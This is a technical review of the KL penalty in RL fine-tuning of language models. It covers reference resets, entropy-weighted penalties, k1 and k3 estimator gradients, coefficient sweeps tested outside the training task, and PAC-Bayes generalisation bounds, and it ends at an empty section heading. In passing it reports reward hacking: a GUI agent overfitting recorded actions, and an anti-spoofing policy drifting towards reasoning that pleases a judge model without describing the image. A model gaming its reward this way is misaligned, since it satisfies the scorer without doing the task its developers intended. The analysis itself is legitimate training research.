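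*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, lists removing the KL penalty among several changes to GRPO. The developers wanted less restricted updates, and they report that removing the penalty caused neither over-optimisation nor unstable training. Ackermann and colleagues write that GLM-4.5 was also trained without the penalty. They list Kimi K2 among the models that kept it for stability, but Lambert writes that K2, like K3, had no penalty.

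### Replacing the reference during training

ProRL (prolonged RL), a training recipe from NVIDIA, keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) applied it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that could already write coherent chains of reasoning. They trained the model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with a KL coefficient of only 0.0001.

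They think the argument for removing the penalty applies mainly to models that have not yet gone through supervised fine-tuning. They compared β = 0.0001 with β = 0, but the comparison concerned entropy. Without a penalty, the policy soon concentrated on a narrow range of responses. The small penalty and DAPO's looser limit on raising token probabilities each slowed this, so they used both.

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later version of the model had gone through 3,000 RL steps. The introduction to *Scaling Up RL* mentions "hundreds of thousands of steps", which is hard to reconcile with its computing budget. Its 16,000 GPU hours on 32 GPUs amount to 500 hours of training. At 200,000 steps, the policy would have nine seconds per step to write thousands of long responses.

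The researchers monitored validation scores and KL, and did a reset when scores fell or stopped improving, sometimes with a sudden spike in KL, rather than on a fixed schedule. At each reset, they made a recent copy of the policy the new reference and cleared the optimiser's state, which includes running averages of past gradients. Their explanation is that the KL term had come to dominate the loss and was shrinking the policy's updates.

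That is plausible, but a large share of the loss does not necessarily mean a large share of the update. GRPO's scores for each prompt average to zero, so the reward part of the loss is close to zero by construction, even when its gradient is large. Comparing the gradients of the two parts would be a better test.

The first reset is the best evidence that the method works. When the researchers extended the first run without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. When they reset and continued with the same settings, validation scores kept improving. But the reset changed both the reference model and the optimiser's state, and they did not test either change alone. Across the next six runs, they also introduced new training data, a penalty for responses that never ended, more responses per prompt and finally a longer context window.

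Over the whole process, average scores rose by about 15 percentage points on mathematics, 14 on programming and 55 on logic puzzles. The benchmarks used new problems from the same domains as the training data, and the puzzles were new examples of the same 96 types. Some of the improvement on puzzles came from formatting, because the initial model often ignored the required answer format, even on easy puzzles. The validation set also included parts of the benchmarks used for the final scores, so the researchers chose when to reset partly based on results on test problems. These points don't cast doubt on the improvement itself, but they make it weak evidence of transfer to unfamiliar tasks.

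Resets did not keep the policy improving indefinitely either. In *BroRL*, mathematics performance levelled off at 3,000 steps and then declined, even though the recipe included periodic resets. Progress resumed when the researchers sampled 512 responses per prompt instead of 16. The policy seems to have had too few good responses to learn from by then, and resetting the reference does not provide more.

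### The distance that a reset hides

Resetting the reference sets the logged KL to zero without changing the policy. The policy's distance from the original model can then grow much faster than the logged KL.

If training reaches the optimum of the penalised objective in every round and each round starts from the last one's result, the factors of exp(reward/β) accumulate:

policy after k rounds ∝ base · exp(k · reward/β)

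Ackermann and colleagues point out that the result of k rounds is also the optimum of a single run with a coefficient of β/k. Suppose the base model's rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 0.71. Each round then raises the average reward by 1.41 and ends with a KL divergence of 1 nat from the latest reference, but the divergence from the base model grows with the square of the number of rounds.

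| Rounds | KL(policy \|\| latest reference), nats | KL(policy \|\| base), nats | β for the same optimum without resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.07 |

The logged KL can therefore stay at or below 1 nat while the policy moves 100 nats from its original model. In this example, every round pushes the policy in the same direction. If each of the ten rounds changed an independent aspect of its behaviour, the total would be 10 nats, and it would be lower if some rounds undid earlier changes. *Scaling Up RL* plots KL throughout its runs, but after the first reset a low value shows only that the policy is close to a more recent version of itself. Measuring the total would require comparing the final policy with the original model.

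Some developers want the penalty to slow the policy's drift from the base model without capping it. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that rewards shorter reasoning. A policy that changes too quickly under this reward can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. The method therefore penalises KL from a reference that it regularly resets to the current policy, which keeps each change small but does not limit the total. When such a method works, it is evidence for moving slowly, not for staying close to the base model.

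The summarisation experiments of Ackermann and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of resets from the effect of distance from the initial model. They measured KL from the initial model and used a large reward model as the gold standard. One policy had a fixed reference and β = 0.06. Another had β = 0.3 and a new reference every 200 steps, so after five rounds the two should have had the same optimum. Their proxy rewards were similar at that point, but the policy with resets had a much higher gold reward. On a plot of gold reward against KL from the initial model, no fixed coefficient matched the resets. Policies at a similar distance from the initial model can evidently differ a good deal in quality, depending on how they reached it.

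The researchers also kept the original reference and lowered β each round, to β/2 in the second, β/3 in the third, and so on. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets. The result suggests that an oversized penalty isn't the whole problem, contrary to what NVIDIA's explanation implies, though lowering β might be enough with verifiable rewards. The researchers' explanation is that long rounds lead the policy to regions where the reward changes little between similar responses and the reward model is more accurate, and the next round then starts from there.

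The advantage of resets depended on the model and dataset. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gold model preferred the generated summary to the dataset's own 62.2% of the time without resets and 78.1% with them. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the figures were 82.5% and 82.0%. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, resets did worse than an ordinary KL penalty at two of three model sizes. All of these tests used new prompts from the training task.

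### Relaxing the penalty where the base model is uncertain

Resets relax the penalty on everything the policy has learned so far. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, instead keep the original reference and reduce the penalty at particular tokens. They reasoned that a base model's predictions are worth preserving where it is confident, and that where it is unsure the policy should be free to explore. They multiply each token's KL term by

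weight = [ (H_max − H) / H_max ]ᵇ

where H is the entropy of the base model's prediction at that position and H_max is the highest entropy possible. The fraction is 1 when the base model is certain of the next token and 0 when it considers all tokens equally likely. The exponent b makes the weight fall quickly in between. (The paper calls it β, although it is not the KL coefficient.) In the main experiment, b was 150. A certainty of 0.999 then gives a weight of 0.86, 0.99 gives 0.22, and 0.87 gives about one in a billion.

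The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to add numbers of up to seven digits and write out its working. They then used RL to teach it to add eight-digit numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Before RL, the model solved 49% of sums in which both numbers had eight digits. Most failures began at a few positions where the model had to copy the additional digit but instead closed the bracket too soon or skipped a digit. Its certainty at these positions was on average 0.13 lower than elsewhere, which was enough for the weighting to remove almost all of the penalty.

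The policy with the weighted penalty learned the longer sums significantly better than one with the standard penalty, apparently because the standard penalty was undoing what the policy had learned from the reward. With the standard penalty, the probability of the right token at two of these positions often rose and then fell back to about its original level, whereas with the weighted penalty it rose and stayed high.

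But some penalty still seems to have been useful. Exponents from 10 to 500 did modestly better than the standard penalty, though the error margins across nine random seeds were wide. Performance collapsed at an exponent of 10,000, where even a certainty of 0.999 gives a weight of only 0.00005, so the policy had almost no penalty to preserve the parts of the procedure it already knew.

Eight-digit addition was new to the base model but was the training task for RL, so the experiment shows that a selective penalty can help a policy learn something beyond its pretraining. Vassoyan and colleagues did not test the trained policy on nine-digit sums or check whether it still added shorter numbers as well as before. They also acknowledge that the weighting does not help where the base model is certain and wrong, because the penalty stays at full strength there.

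The weighting also makes the penalty a poor measure of distance. A policy can change completely at tokens with negligible weights while the penalty stays near zero, so measuring how far the policy has moved also requires logging the ordinary KL.

### Different penalties for different domains

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes thousands of RL steps on a mixture of reasoning problems, agent tasks and general requests. DeepSeek's researchers found that the best strength for the KL penalty varied by domain and that in mathematics, for example, a weak penalty or none could improve performance. They do not give the coefficients or the size of the improvement.

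They also changed how they estimate the penalty, which matters more as the policy moves further from its reference. If the policy samples a token that it considers a thousand times less likely than the reference does, k3 in the loss pushes that token's log-probability back up with a weight of 999. The gradient of the reverse KL would use a weight of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The researchers say such tokens make updates noisy and training unstable. To correct this, they multiply k3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the response, which gives the correct gradient on average.

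*Scaling Up RL* used the uncorrected k3 estimator. Some of the problems in its long runs may therefore have come from the estimator rather than from the policy's distance from the reference model. A reset would fix either problem for a while, because it makes the two models' probabilities equal again.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* also has a safeguard that uses a different KL, between the current policy and the slightly older one that generated the responses. It averages the log-ratio over each response's tokens and leaves out low-scoring responses for which the average is too high. Lambert sees a general shift towards such controls as models learn to use tools over many turns. In the terminal-agent recipe he helped develop, instability increased beyond ten turns and was absent below five. The main danger there was drift from the policy that generated the data, which can be large even when the current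 policy is still close to its base model.

DeepSeek's finding about mathematics fits the view that a KL penalty is most useful when the reward is unreliable. DeepSeek uses rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks, while a language model scores the general requests against written criteria. The effect of the weaker penalty outside mathematics is less clear. All the domains share one set of weights, so a penalty on general requests may preserve abilities that unpenalised training on mathematics would otherwise damage.

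## KL coefficient sweeps tested outside the training task

DeepSeek's researchers tuned the KL penalty for each domain but did not publish the scores behind their choices. Other groups have trained the same model several times with different values of the KL coefficient, β, and tested each version on tasks or datasets outside its training. A larger β should keep the policy closer to the reference model, so such a sweep almost directly tests whether staying close improves performance outside training. This assumes that the training code applies the penalty correctly, which the version popularised by GRPO does not.

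### The gradient behind each estimate

A penalty affects the policy only through its gradient, the direction in which it pushes the weights. The policy enters the definition of KL twice: it appears in the log-ratio, and it determines which responses the average covers. A change in the weights alters both. Let k be any estimate of the KL from a sampled response, and let s be the gradient of ln policy(y) with respect to the weights. The product rule then gives

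gradient of E[k] = E[gradient of k] + E[k · s]

Adding k to the loss and differentiating it gives only the first term of the gradient. Subtracting k from the reward treats k as a fixed number, so the RL update gives only the second term. Whether either term is enough on its own depends on which KL estimate is used for k.

The probabilities always sum to one, so the average of s over the policy's own responses is zero. The rest follows from this.

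The gradient of k1 (ln policy − ln reference) is s, because the reference model is frozen. The average of s is zero, so using k1 in the loss applies no penalty on average. The second term is therefore the whole KL gradient, so using k1 in the reward is correct.

For k3, which adds r − 1, the gradient is s − r · s. The s term again averages to zero. In the other term, the factor r = reference/policy converts an average over the policy's responses into one over the reference model's, which gives the gradient of KL(reference || policy). So k3 in the loss penalises the forward KL. Putting k3 in the reward instead gives the gradient of the reverse KL minus the gradient of the forward KL. k3 gives the correct gradient, that of the reverse KL, only when it is used in both the loss and the reward.

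In the two-word example, the policy has a single weight, the log-odds of "yes", and the reference gives each word a probability of 0.5. A positive number in the table means the penalty pushes the policy back towards the reference.

| Estimate and placement | Policy gives "yes" 0.9 | Policy gives "yes" 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (correct) | 0.198 | 0.045 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | 0.490 |
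| k3 in the reward | −0.202 | −0.445 |

Putting k3 in the reward makes the "penalty" push the policy away from the reference, and the push gets stronger as the policy moves further away. If k3 is in the loss instead, it pulls the policy in the right direction, but about twice as strongly as intended at 0.9 and eleven times as strongly at 0.99. Tang and Munos point out that this pull comes entirely from the r − 1 term, which was included only to reduce noise.

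Using k3 in the loss also changes the optimum. If "yes" has a reward of 1 and β is 0.455, the optimal probability of "yes" is 0.82 instead of the intended 0.90. Reaching 0.90 requires lowering β to 0.225, about half its original value.

In longer responses, an early token affects which contexts the policy reaches later. Tang and Munos show that a token-by-token penalty in the loss ignores this effect. In the earlier two-word example, the policy's second word differs from the reference only after an opening "no". Making "no" more likely again would make that context more common, so the full gradient on the opening word is 0.140, not 0.198. A k1 penalty in the reward captures this effect if each token's share includes the log-ratios of all later tokens.

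Another repair is to use half the squared log-ratio in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that this gives the correct token-level gradient when the policy learns from its own current responses, even though it is a biased estimate of the KL itself. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains why multiplying k3 by a probability ratio, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* does, also works. The ratio equals 1 for current responses, so the value of k3 doesn't change, but differentiating the ratio supplies the missing E[k · s].

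### Stable and unstable runs

Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations on the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both on the 7,500 MATH problems with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, always using the initial model as the reference. In the main runs, they used each batch of responses for a single update, so the policy learned only from its own latest responses.

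In theory, k1 in the loss should have behaved like no penalty, because its gradient averages zero. For Qwen it did at two of the four coefficients, but training became unstable at the other two. Llama was unstable at three of the four. The gradient still pushes the weights at random on each batch, and a larger coefficient makes the pushes larger. With four updates per batch, Qwen collapsed at every coefficient.

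Runs with k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient. Shah and colleagues suggest that high bias and variance may be the cause. Judging by the signs in the table, the more specific cause seems to be a term that rewards the policy for moving away from the reference.

The two remaining combinations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, trained stably. In an asynchronous setup, where the policy learns from responses that older versions of it generated, training became unstable without a penalty but stayed stable with either combination at a β of only 0.005. A program checked the answers, so this benefit of the penalty had nothing to do with errors in the reward.

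### Scores on mathematics and science

After 250 steps, the researchers tested the stable versions on MATH-500 and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The table gives Qwen's accuracy, with the three sciences averaged.

| β | MATH-500, k1 in reward | MATH-500, k3 in loss | Science, k1 in reward | Science, k3 in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64.0% | 61.3% | 52.9% | 44.2% |
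| 0.1 | 61.4% | 58.8% | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| 0.3 | 51.7% | 49.8% | 26.0% | 24.5% |
| 1 | 38.3% | 37.8% | 18.4% | 16.9% |

A stronger penalty lowered every score, and the science scores fell proportionally more than the mathematics scores. Llama showed much the same pattern at the two coefficients with published results. With k1 in the reward, its science average was 44.3% before RL, 66.1% after RL at β = 0.05, and 62.0% at β = 0.1. The only Llama score that rose with the stronger penalty was MATH-500 with k3 in the loss, which went from 41.9% to 43.4% as β doubled.

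If staying close to the base model improved performance on other tasks, science scores should have risen with the KL coefficient β over at least part of the range, but they did not. Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen with β = 0, and lower coefficients gave higher accuracy on the MATH test set. They report no science scores for the β = 0 run, so their study doesn't show whether a β of 0.05 is better or worse than no penalty outside mathematics.

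Qwen's starting point also makes the result less general than it looks. The researchers trained and tested it with a chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The base model scored 13.6% on the science questions with the template and 31.0% without it, while guessing among four options would give 25%. So much of the improvement in science may have come from learning to give a usable answer in an unfamiliar format. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to a model that fails at this, and at β = 0.3 and above, the trained policy scored lower than the untrained model did without the template.

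This explanation fits the Llama model less well, because that model had already learned to use its template. Its science score still rose by more than 20 points after training on mathematics, which is a surprisingly large gain. Part of the gain could come from sampling the models' answers at a temperature of 1, which keeps all the randomness in their predictions. RL usually makes predictions less random, which reduces chance errors. Testing at a lower temperature would show how much of the gain is knowledge or reasoning that carried over.

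### Correct gradients and stronger penalties

At equal β, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss in all of these comparisons. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative advantage was 19% in science and 6% in mathematics. For Llama it was 4% in science and 16% in mathematics. Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the correct gradient. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, also recommends putting the KL term in the reward and cites a large advantage on out-of-domain tests. This fits Qwen's results much better than Llama's.

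However, the same β can restrain the policy by different amounts under k1 and k3. In the two-word example, k3 in the loss needs only half the β that k1 needs to hold the policy at the same point. Comparing the published scores for k1 at β = 0.1 with those for k3 at β = 0.05 gives a rough check of whether something similar happened in training.

| Model | Configuration | MATH-500 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
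| Qwen2.5-7B | k1 in reward, β = 0.1 | 61.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | k3 in loss, β = 0.05 | 61.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | k1 in reward, β = 0.1 | 46.2% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | k3 in loss, β = 0.05 | 41.9% | 63.8% |

For Qwen, doubling β almost exactly cancels the advantage of the correct gradient. For Llama, the advantage remains on MATH-500 but reverses in science. These results don't establish that correct gradients lead to better generalisation. Much of the difference may be because k3 in the loss restrains the policy more at any given β, and less restraint was better in this sweep.

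Another experiment rules out the possibility that k3 is a poor estimate wherever it is used. With β = 0.1 and 150 steps, Qwen averaged 48% in science with k3 in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient, and 36% with k3 in the loss alone. Both runs again used the same coefficient, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the gradient's direction from that of its strength either.

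Shah and colleagues also measured the forward KL, KL(reference || policy), during training, on MATH test problems and on the MMLU biology questions. Few studies measure divergence on the prompts of an out-of-domain test, where it should be most informative. The policies trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the base model by this measure on both sets, but they answered fewer biology questions correctly (52.5% against 64.7% at β = 0.05). Their low forward KL is unsurprising, since k3 in the loss penalises something close to it, and the paper doesn't give the reverse KL for comparison. The researchers say these measurements do not directly explain the difference in scores.

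### Agents that learn from recorded actions

The penalty had a different effect when the reward was less reliable. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to operate phone apps and websites from screenshots, using recordings of completed tasks. At each step, the policy chose an action, such as tapping a point or typing a word, and earned most of its reward only if the action matched the recorded one. But often several actions would work. If a user can open a page from either a menu or a search bar, and the recording shows the menu, a policy that chooses the search bar misses most of the reward.

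The researchers first fine-tuned each model on demonstrations and used the fine-tuned model as the reference. They then ran GRPO with and without a KL penalty, using a β of 0.001 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.005 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Training rewards rose almost identically in both cases, but without the penalty, performance on the evaluation sets declined during training and the policy's entropy fell sharply.

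They also tried four KL coefficients with the 3-billion-parameter model. AndroidControl tests single steps from a dataset that also supplied some of the training data. The table gives the share of steps the model got right in one attempt and the share it got right at least once in four attempts. AndroidWorld tests whole tasks in working apps.

| Training | AndroidControl, one attempt | AndroidControl, four attempts | AndroidWorld |
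|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 44.5% | 64.6% | 13.0% |
| β = 0 | 49.8% | 58.0% | 21.7% |
| β = 0.001 | 55.8% | 65.8% | 25.2% |
| β = 0.01 | 51.5% | 64.8% | 21.7% |
| β = 0.05 | 49.8% | 66.1% | 20.0% |

RL improved performance on AndroidWorld at every setting, and most with the smallest nonzero penalty. The percentages convert to 29 of 115 tasks for the best run and 25 for the run without a penalty, a gap that could easily be chance. Two runs that started from a less carefully fine-tuned model had a gap of the same size in the same direction, which makes chance slightly less likely. On a third benchmark, made up of steps on websites, the run without a penalty had the best single-attempt score, 43.8% against 42.7% with β = 0.001.

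Without a penalty, RL lowered the four-attempt score from 64.6% to 58.0%, even as it raised the single-attempt score. The policy chose the right action more often on its first attempt, but when that attempt failed, it was less likely to find the right action in the next three. All three penalties prevented the drop in the four-attempt score.

Yang and colleagues describe the decline as reward hacking, and the faulty reward probably contributed. But AndroidControl scores actions much as the training reward does, by checking their type, text and position against a recorded answer, so a policy that merely exploited this criterion should have kept improving there. The decline on new steps looks more like ordinary overfitting. *GUI-Libra* is therefore some of the better evidence that a small penalty can help on unseen prompts from the training task.

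The paper's theoretical argument is weaker than its experiments. It bounds how far the policy can stray from the screens in the recordings by a term proportional to

(number of steps) · √(2 · KL) / (probability of the rarest recorded screen)

If all 40,000 recorded steps show different screens, this term exceeds 100,000 for a 20-step task with a KL of 0.01 nats at each step. The lower bound on the success rate is then far below zero. The formula gives a reason to expect a penalty to help, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the benefit or choose β.

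### A narrow optimum in face anti-spoofing

Yu and Yu (2026), in *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing*, report that a KL penalty can be too weak or too strong to help on other datasets. Face anti-spoofing means telling a real face from a printed photo, a replayed video or a mask. Yu and Yu fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on one dataset, CelebA-Spoof, then applied RL. Half of the reward depended on the model's verdict, and most of the rest came from a larger model that judged whether the reasoning described things present in the image.

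The policy was also tested on two other datasets with different cameras and lighting. The table gives the average of the error rates for accepting fakes and rejecting real faces. Lower is better, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| Training | CelebA-Spoof (training dataset) | LCC-FASD | MSU-MFSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.033 | 0.288 | 0.431 |
| β = 0.04 | 0.035 | 0.280 | 0.432 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.273 | 0.409 |
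| β = 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.285 | 0.428 |

At β = 0.2, the score on the training dataset was the best of the four, but almost all the improvement on the other two datasets disappeared. Yu and Yu conclude that the policy could no longer move far enough to learn better-grounded reasoning. At β = 0.04, they think it drifted towards reasoning that scored well with the judge without describing the image.

The data can't support either explanation, though both are plausible. The researchers repeated only the β = 0.1 run with other random seeds, and its error on MSU-MFSD ranged from 0.404 to 0.427. The highest of those errors is nearly the same as that of the single run at β = 0.2. They also compared the settings on the same datasets they used for the final results, which favours whichever run was lucky. An error of 0.409 is also not far from guessing, so the sweep compares small changes in a policy that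 transfers poorly at any β.

### When there is almost no gap to close

A KL penalty can only reduce a generalisation gap if there is one. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the gap on common benchmarks. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training set and another on its test set, then scored both on the test set. They defined the gap as how much more accurate the second copy was, as a percentage of its own accuracy. This measures how much a model gains from practising on the test questions themselves, whereas the usual gap is the difference between training and test scores.

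With RL, training on the test set instead of the training set improved test accuracy very little. On HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 52.2% to 75.2% after training on the training set and to 75.6% after training on the test set. The difference was much larger with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to MATH, where the same model scored 42.0% after training on the training set and 64.2% after training on the test set.

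The researchers then repeated the RL comparison with two KL coefficients.

| Benchmark | β | Trained on training set | Trained on test set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.001 | 90.58% | 91.33% | 0.82% |
| GSM8K | 0.05 | 91.24% | 91.47% | 0.25% |
| MATH | 0.001 | 73.68% | 74.86% | 1.58% |
| MATH | 0.05 | 73.65% | 73.86% | 0.28% |

On both benchmarks, the stronger penalty narrowed the gap between the model trained on the test set and the normally trained model, as expected if it limits memorisation. On MATH, the gap narrowed entirely because the model trained on the test set scored lower. Raising β fiftyfold changed the normally trained model's accuracy by 0.03 points. Even training on the test questions would have raised that accuracy by only about one point, which leaves very little improvement on new problems of the same kind for KL to predict.

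Larger differences appeared when the test problems were less like the training problems. Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on groups of 80 at increasing distance from the training set, measured by text similarity. The 7-billion-parameter model improved by 7.25 points on the nearest group and got 2.5 points worse on the farthest. A 3-billion-parameter model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. With 80 problems per group, these losses are only two or three problems, but both models declined steadily with distance. A KL penalty might make a difference on this kind of test, but the researchers did not vary the penalty there.

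### Reading the sweeps together

The studies tried different ranges of coefficients, so their results could fit a single curve on which a small penalty helps and a larger one hurts. The smallest non-zero coefficient in the MATH sweep, 0.05, was the largest in *GUI-Libra*. Shah and colleagues may have missed a peak at 0.001, or there may be no peak when a program checks the answers reliably. Published science scores for the run without a penalty would do much to settle this.

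Even where the ranges overlap, equal coefficients can impose different penalties. Standard GRPO divides each response's score by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, but doesn't divide the penalty in the loss. For a reward of 0 or 1, this doubles the weight of the reward when the policy succeeds half the time and more than triples it when the policy succeeds one time in ten. The same β is then a weaker penalty, relative to the reward, on harder prompts. Shah and colleagues omitted this division in their main runs, while Yang and colleagues used it. Anti-spoofing's best coefficient of 0.1 and *GUI-Libra*'s 0.001 are therefore weak evidence of how far either policy moved.

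Reward quality explains some of the remaining pattern. A small penalty helped most where the reward marked valid actions as wrong. Where the answer check was sound, raising β above 0.05 lowered all of Qwen's scores in the MATH sweep, and raising it from 0.001 to 0.05 changed accuracy on new problems by less than one point in Chen and colleagues' runs. The asynchronous runs are an exception, because the penalty helped there even though the rewards were reliable. The starting model also matters, because staying close to it preserves whatever it does on the new task, including Qwen's failure to answer science questions in a chat format.

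These sweeps all vary β, which affects both how much the policy learns and how far it moves from the base model. When a strong penalty lowers both the mathematics and science scores, the policy may do worse in science simply because it learned less. A fairer test of the argument would compare policies that perform equally well on the training task but differ in KL from the base model. The two Qwen policies that score about 61% on MATH-500 come closest to this, and their science scores differ by only 1.2 points, but the paper does not report reverse KL for either.

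## Generalisation bounds for unseen prompts

A generalisation bound uses a model's performance on the training prompts to guarantee a level of performance on new ones. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") are a family of such guarantees that include a KL divergence from a starting distribution. The smaller this KL, the smaller the drop in performance the bound allows between training prompts and new ones. The KL penalty in RL fine-tuning also favours staying near a starting point, but it compares distributions over responses, while the PAC-Bayes KL compares distributions over model parameters.

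### The price of choosing a model

Suppose a developer fixes a policy before looking at the m training prompts, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The policy's average reward on those prompts is then an ordinary sample mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, it overstates the expected reward on new prompts from the same source by at most

√( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

For 7,500 prompts and δ = 0.05, that is 0.014.

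This guarantee fails after training, because training selects a policy for doing well on these particular prompts. If the developer picks the best of M candidates fixed in advance, the guarantee has to hold for all M at once, which adds ln M to ln(1/δ). Choosing among 1,000 candidates adds 6.9 nats and raises the limit to 0.026.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to any way of choosing. The prior P is a distribution over models, fixed before training. The posterior Q is a distribution over models, chosen afterwards. (In Korbak and colleagues' account, by contrast, the prior was a distribution over texts.) A standard form, which Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, credit to McAllester and Maurer, is

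gap ≤ √( (KL(Q || P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) )

The gap is the average training reward minus the expected reward on new prompts, for models drawn from Q. With m = 7,500, δ = 0.05 and a KL of 100 nats, the logarithm is 8.15 and the gap is at most 0.085. The bound rises to 0.26 at 1,000 nats. From about 15,000 nats it is 1 or more and therefore vacuous, meaning that it rules out no possible gap.

As Tang, Chen and He (2026) note in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, the KL for picking one of M equally likely candidates is ln M. The KL is the same whether the candidates behave almost identically or have nothing in common.

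### Equal response KL, unequal KL over models

The training penalty compares distributions over responses, and a policy can have a small KL over responses but a very large KL over models. Suppose the base model solves each problem of some kind 10% of the time. One policy learns a general method and always succeeds. Another memorises correct answers to the 7,500 training problems and otherwise behaves like the base model. Both can have a perfect training score at the same response KL of 2.3 nats per prompt, but the second still solves new problems only 10% of the time.

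A PAC-Bayes bound can distinguish a general method from a lookup table. One suitable prior selects the general method with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ and otherwise builds a lookup table by drawing an answer to each prompt from the base model. A posterior that always selects the general method has a KL divergence of 100 nats from this prior, so the bound guarantees a success rate of at least 0.915 on new problems. For a posterior restricted to tables with 7,500 correct entries, the divergence is 7,500 · ln 10, or 17,269 nats, and the bound is vacuous.

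This example also limits what any guarantee based only on response KL on the training prompts could achieve. If the base model succeeds with probability p, the memorising policy has a response KL of ln(1/p) and a gap of 1 − p. A valid guarantee therefore has to allow a gap of

1 − exp(−KL)

however many training prompts there are. At 2.3 nats that is 0.9, and even at 0.1 nats it is nearly 0.1. A real network may be unable to memorise so cleanly, but that is a fact about the network, and the response KL contains no information about it.

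The response KL can also be large when the posterior's KL from the prior is small. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to the base model and to a second model, which always writes a response that the base model writes once in a million attempts. A posterior that always picks the second model has a KL of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the prior, but the second model's response KL from the base model is 13.8 nats.

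With a prior over weights, the KL can be large even if the responses don't change at all. In many simple networks, doubling the weight into a unit and halving the weight out of it leaves the output the same. If both weights start at 1, and prior and posterior are normal distributions around the old and new weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, the KL is

(1² + 0.5²) / (2 · 0.01²) = 6,250 nats

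*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) proves that the KL between distributions over functions never exceeds the KL between the distributions over weights that produce them. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) reports that accounting for weight rescalings that leave the function unchanged can turn a vacuous bound into a useful one.

*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) treats a policy as a mixture that draws a predictor from Q and uses its answer. The response KL between the mixtures under Q and P can't exceed KL(Q || P), so a small KL over models implies a small response KL from the prior's average policy. The argument for the penalty depends on the converse, that a small response KL implies a small KL over models, and the memorising policy is a counterexample.

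This link has still been useful in practice. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) derived a penalty from a PAC-Bayes bound for learning from recorded decisions. The penalty keeps the new policy close to the policy that made those decisions. It improved results, but the KL in the bound was again between distributions over models.

### Response divergence in published bounds

Tang and colleagues' bound for RL from human feedback contains both kinds of divergence. KL(Q || P) limits the error from having finitely many prompts. A separate term multiplies the reward model's typical error on its own training data by √(1 + χ²), where χ² measures the divergence between response distributions and grows much faster than KL. If the reward model's data came from the reference model on the same prompts, the multiplier is at least exp(KL/2). At 10 nats that is at least 148, so a typical reward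 error of 0.01 already makes the bound vacuous. With a perfect verifier, the reward error is zero and this term disappears.

Other bounds use response KL for different purposes or only mention it in the training objective:

- *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) limits how far the trained policy falls short of some comparison policy. The formula includes the comparison policy's response KL from the reference, and the limit shrinks as the number of preference comparisons grows. (Aouad and colleagues' bound also uses response KL, but to limit the gain in gold reward.)
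- Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, analyse training with a KL penalty, assuming that the reward is a linear function of known features. Their limit on the gap shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of prompts, but the policy's distance from the reference is not a term in it.
- Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, centre the prior on the pretrained model and describe their KL as "deviation from pretrained behavior". It is nevertheless a KL between distributions over policies.

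None of these bounds limits the drop from training prompts to unseen ones by the trained policy's response KL from its base model.

In a second, more closely related result, Bazinet and colleagues bound the difference between two classifiers' error rates by how often their answers differ on new examples, which need no labels. For text classifiers compressed to 4 bits per weight, the bound was about 2%. Pinsker's inequality similarly guarantees that a policy and its base model have close success rates on new prompts if the KL between their responses there is small enough. But this guarantee requires knowing the KL on the new prompts, and it rules out large improvements as well as large losses.

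### A bound for verifiable rewards

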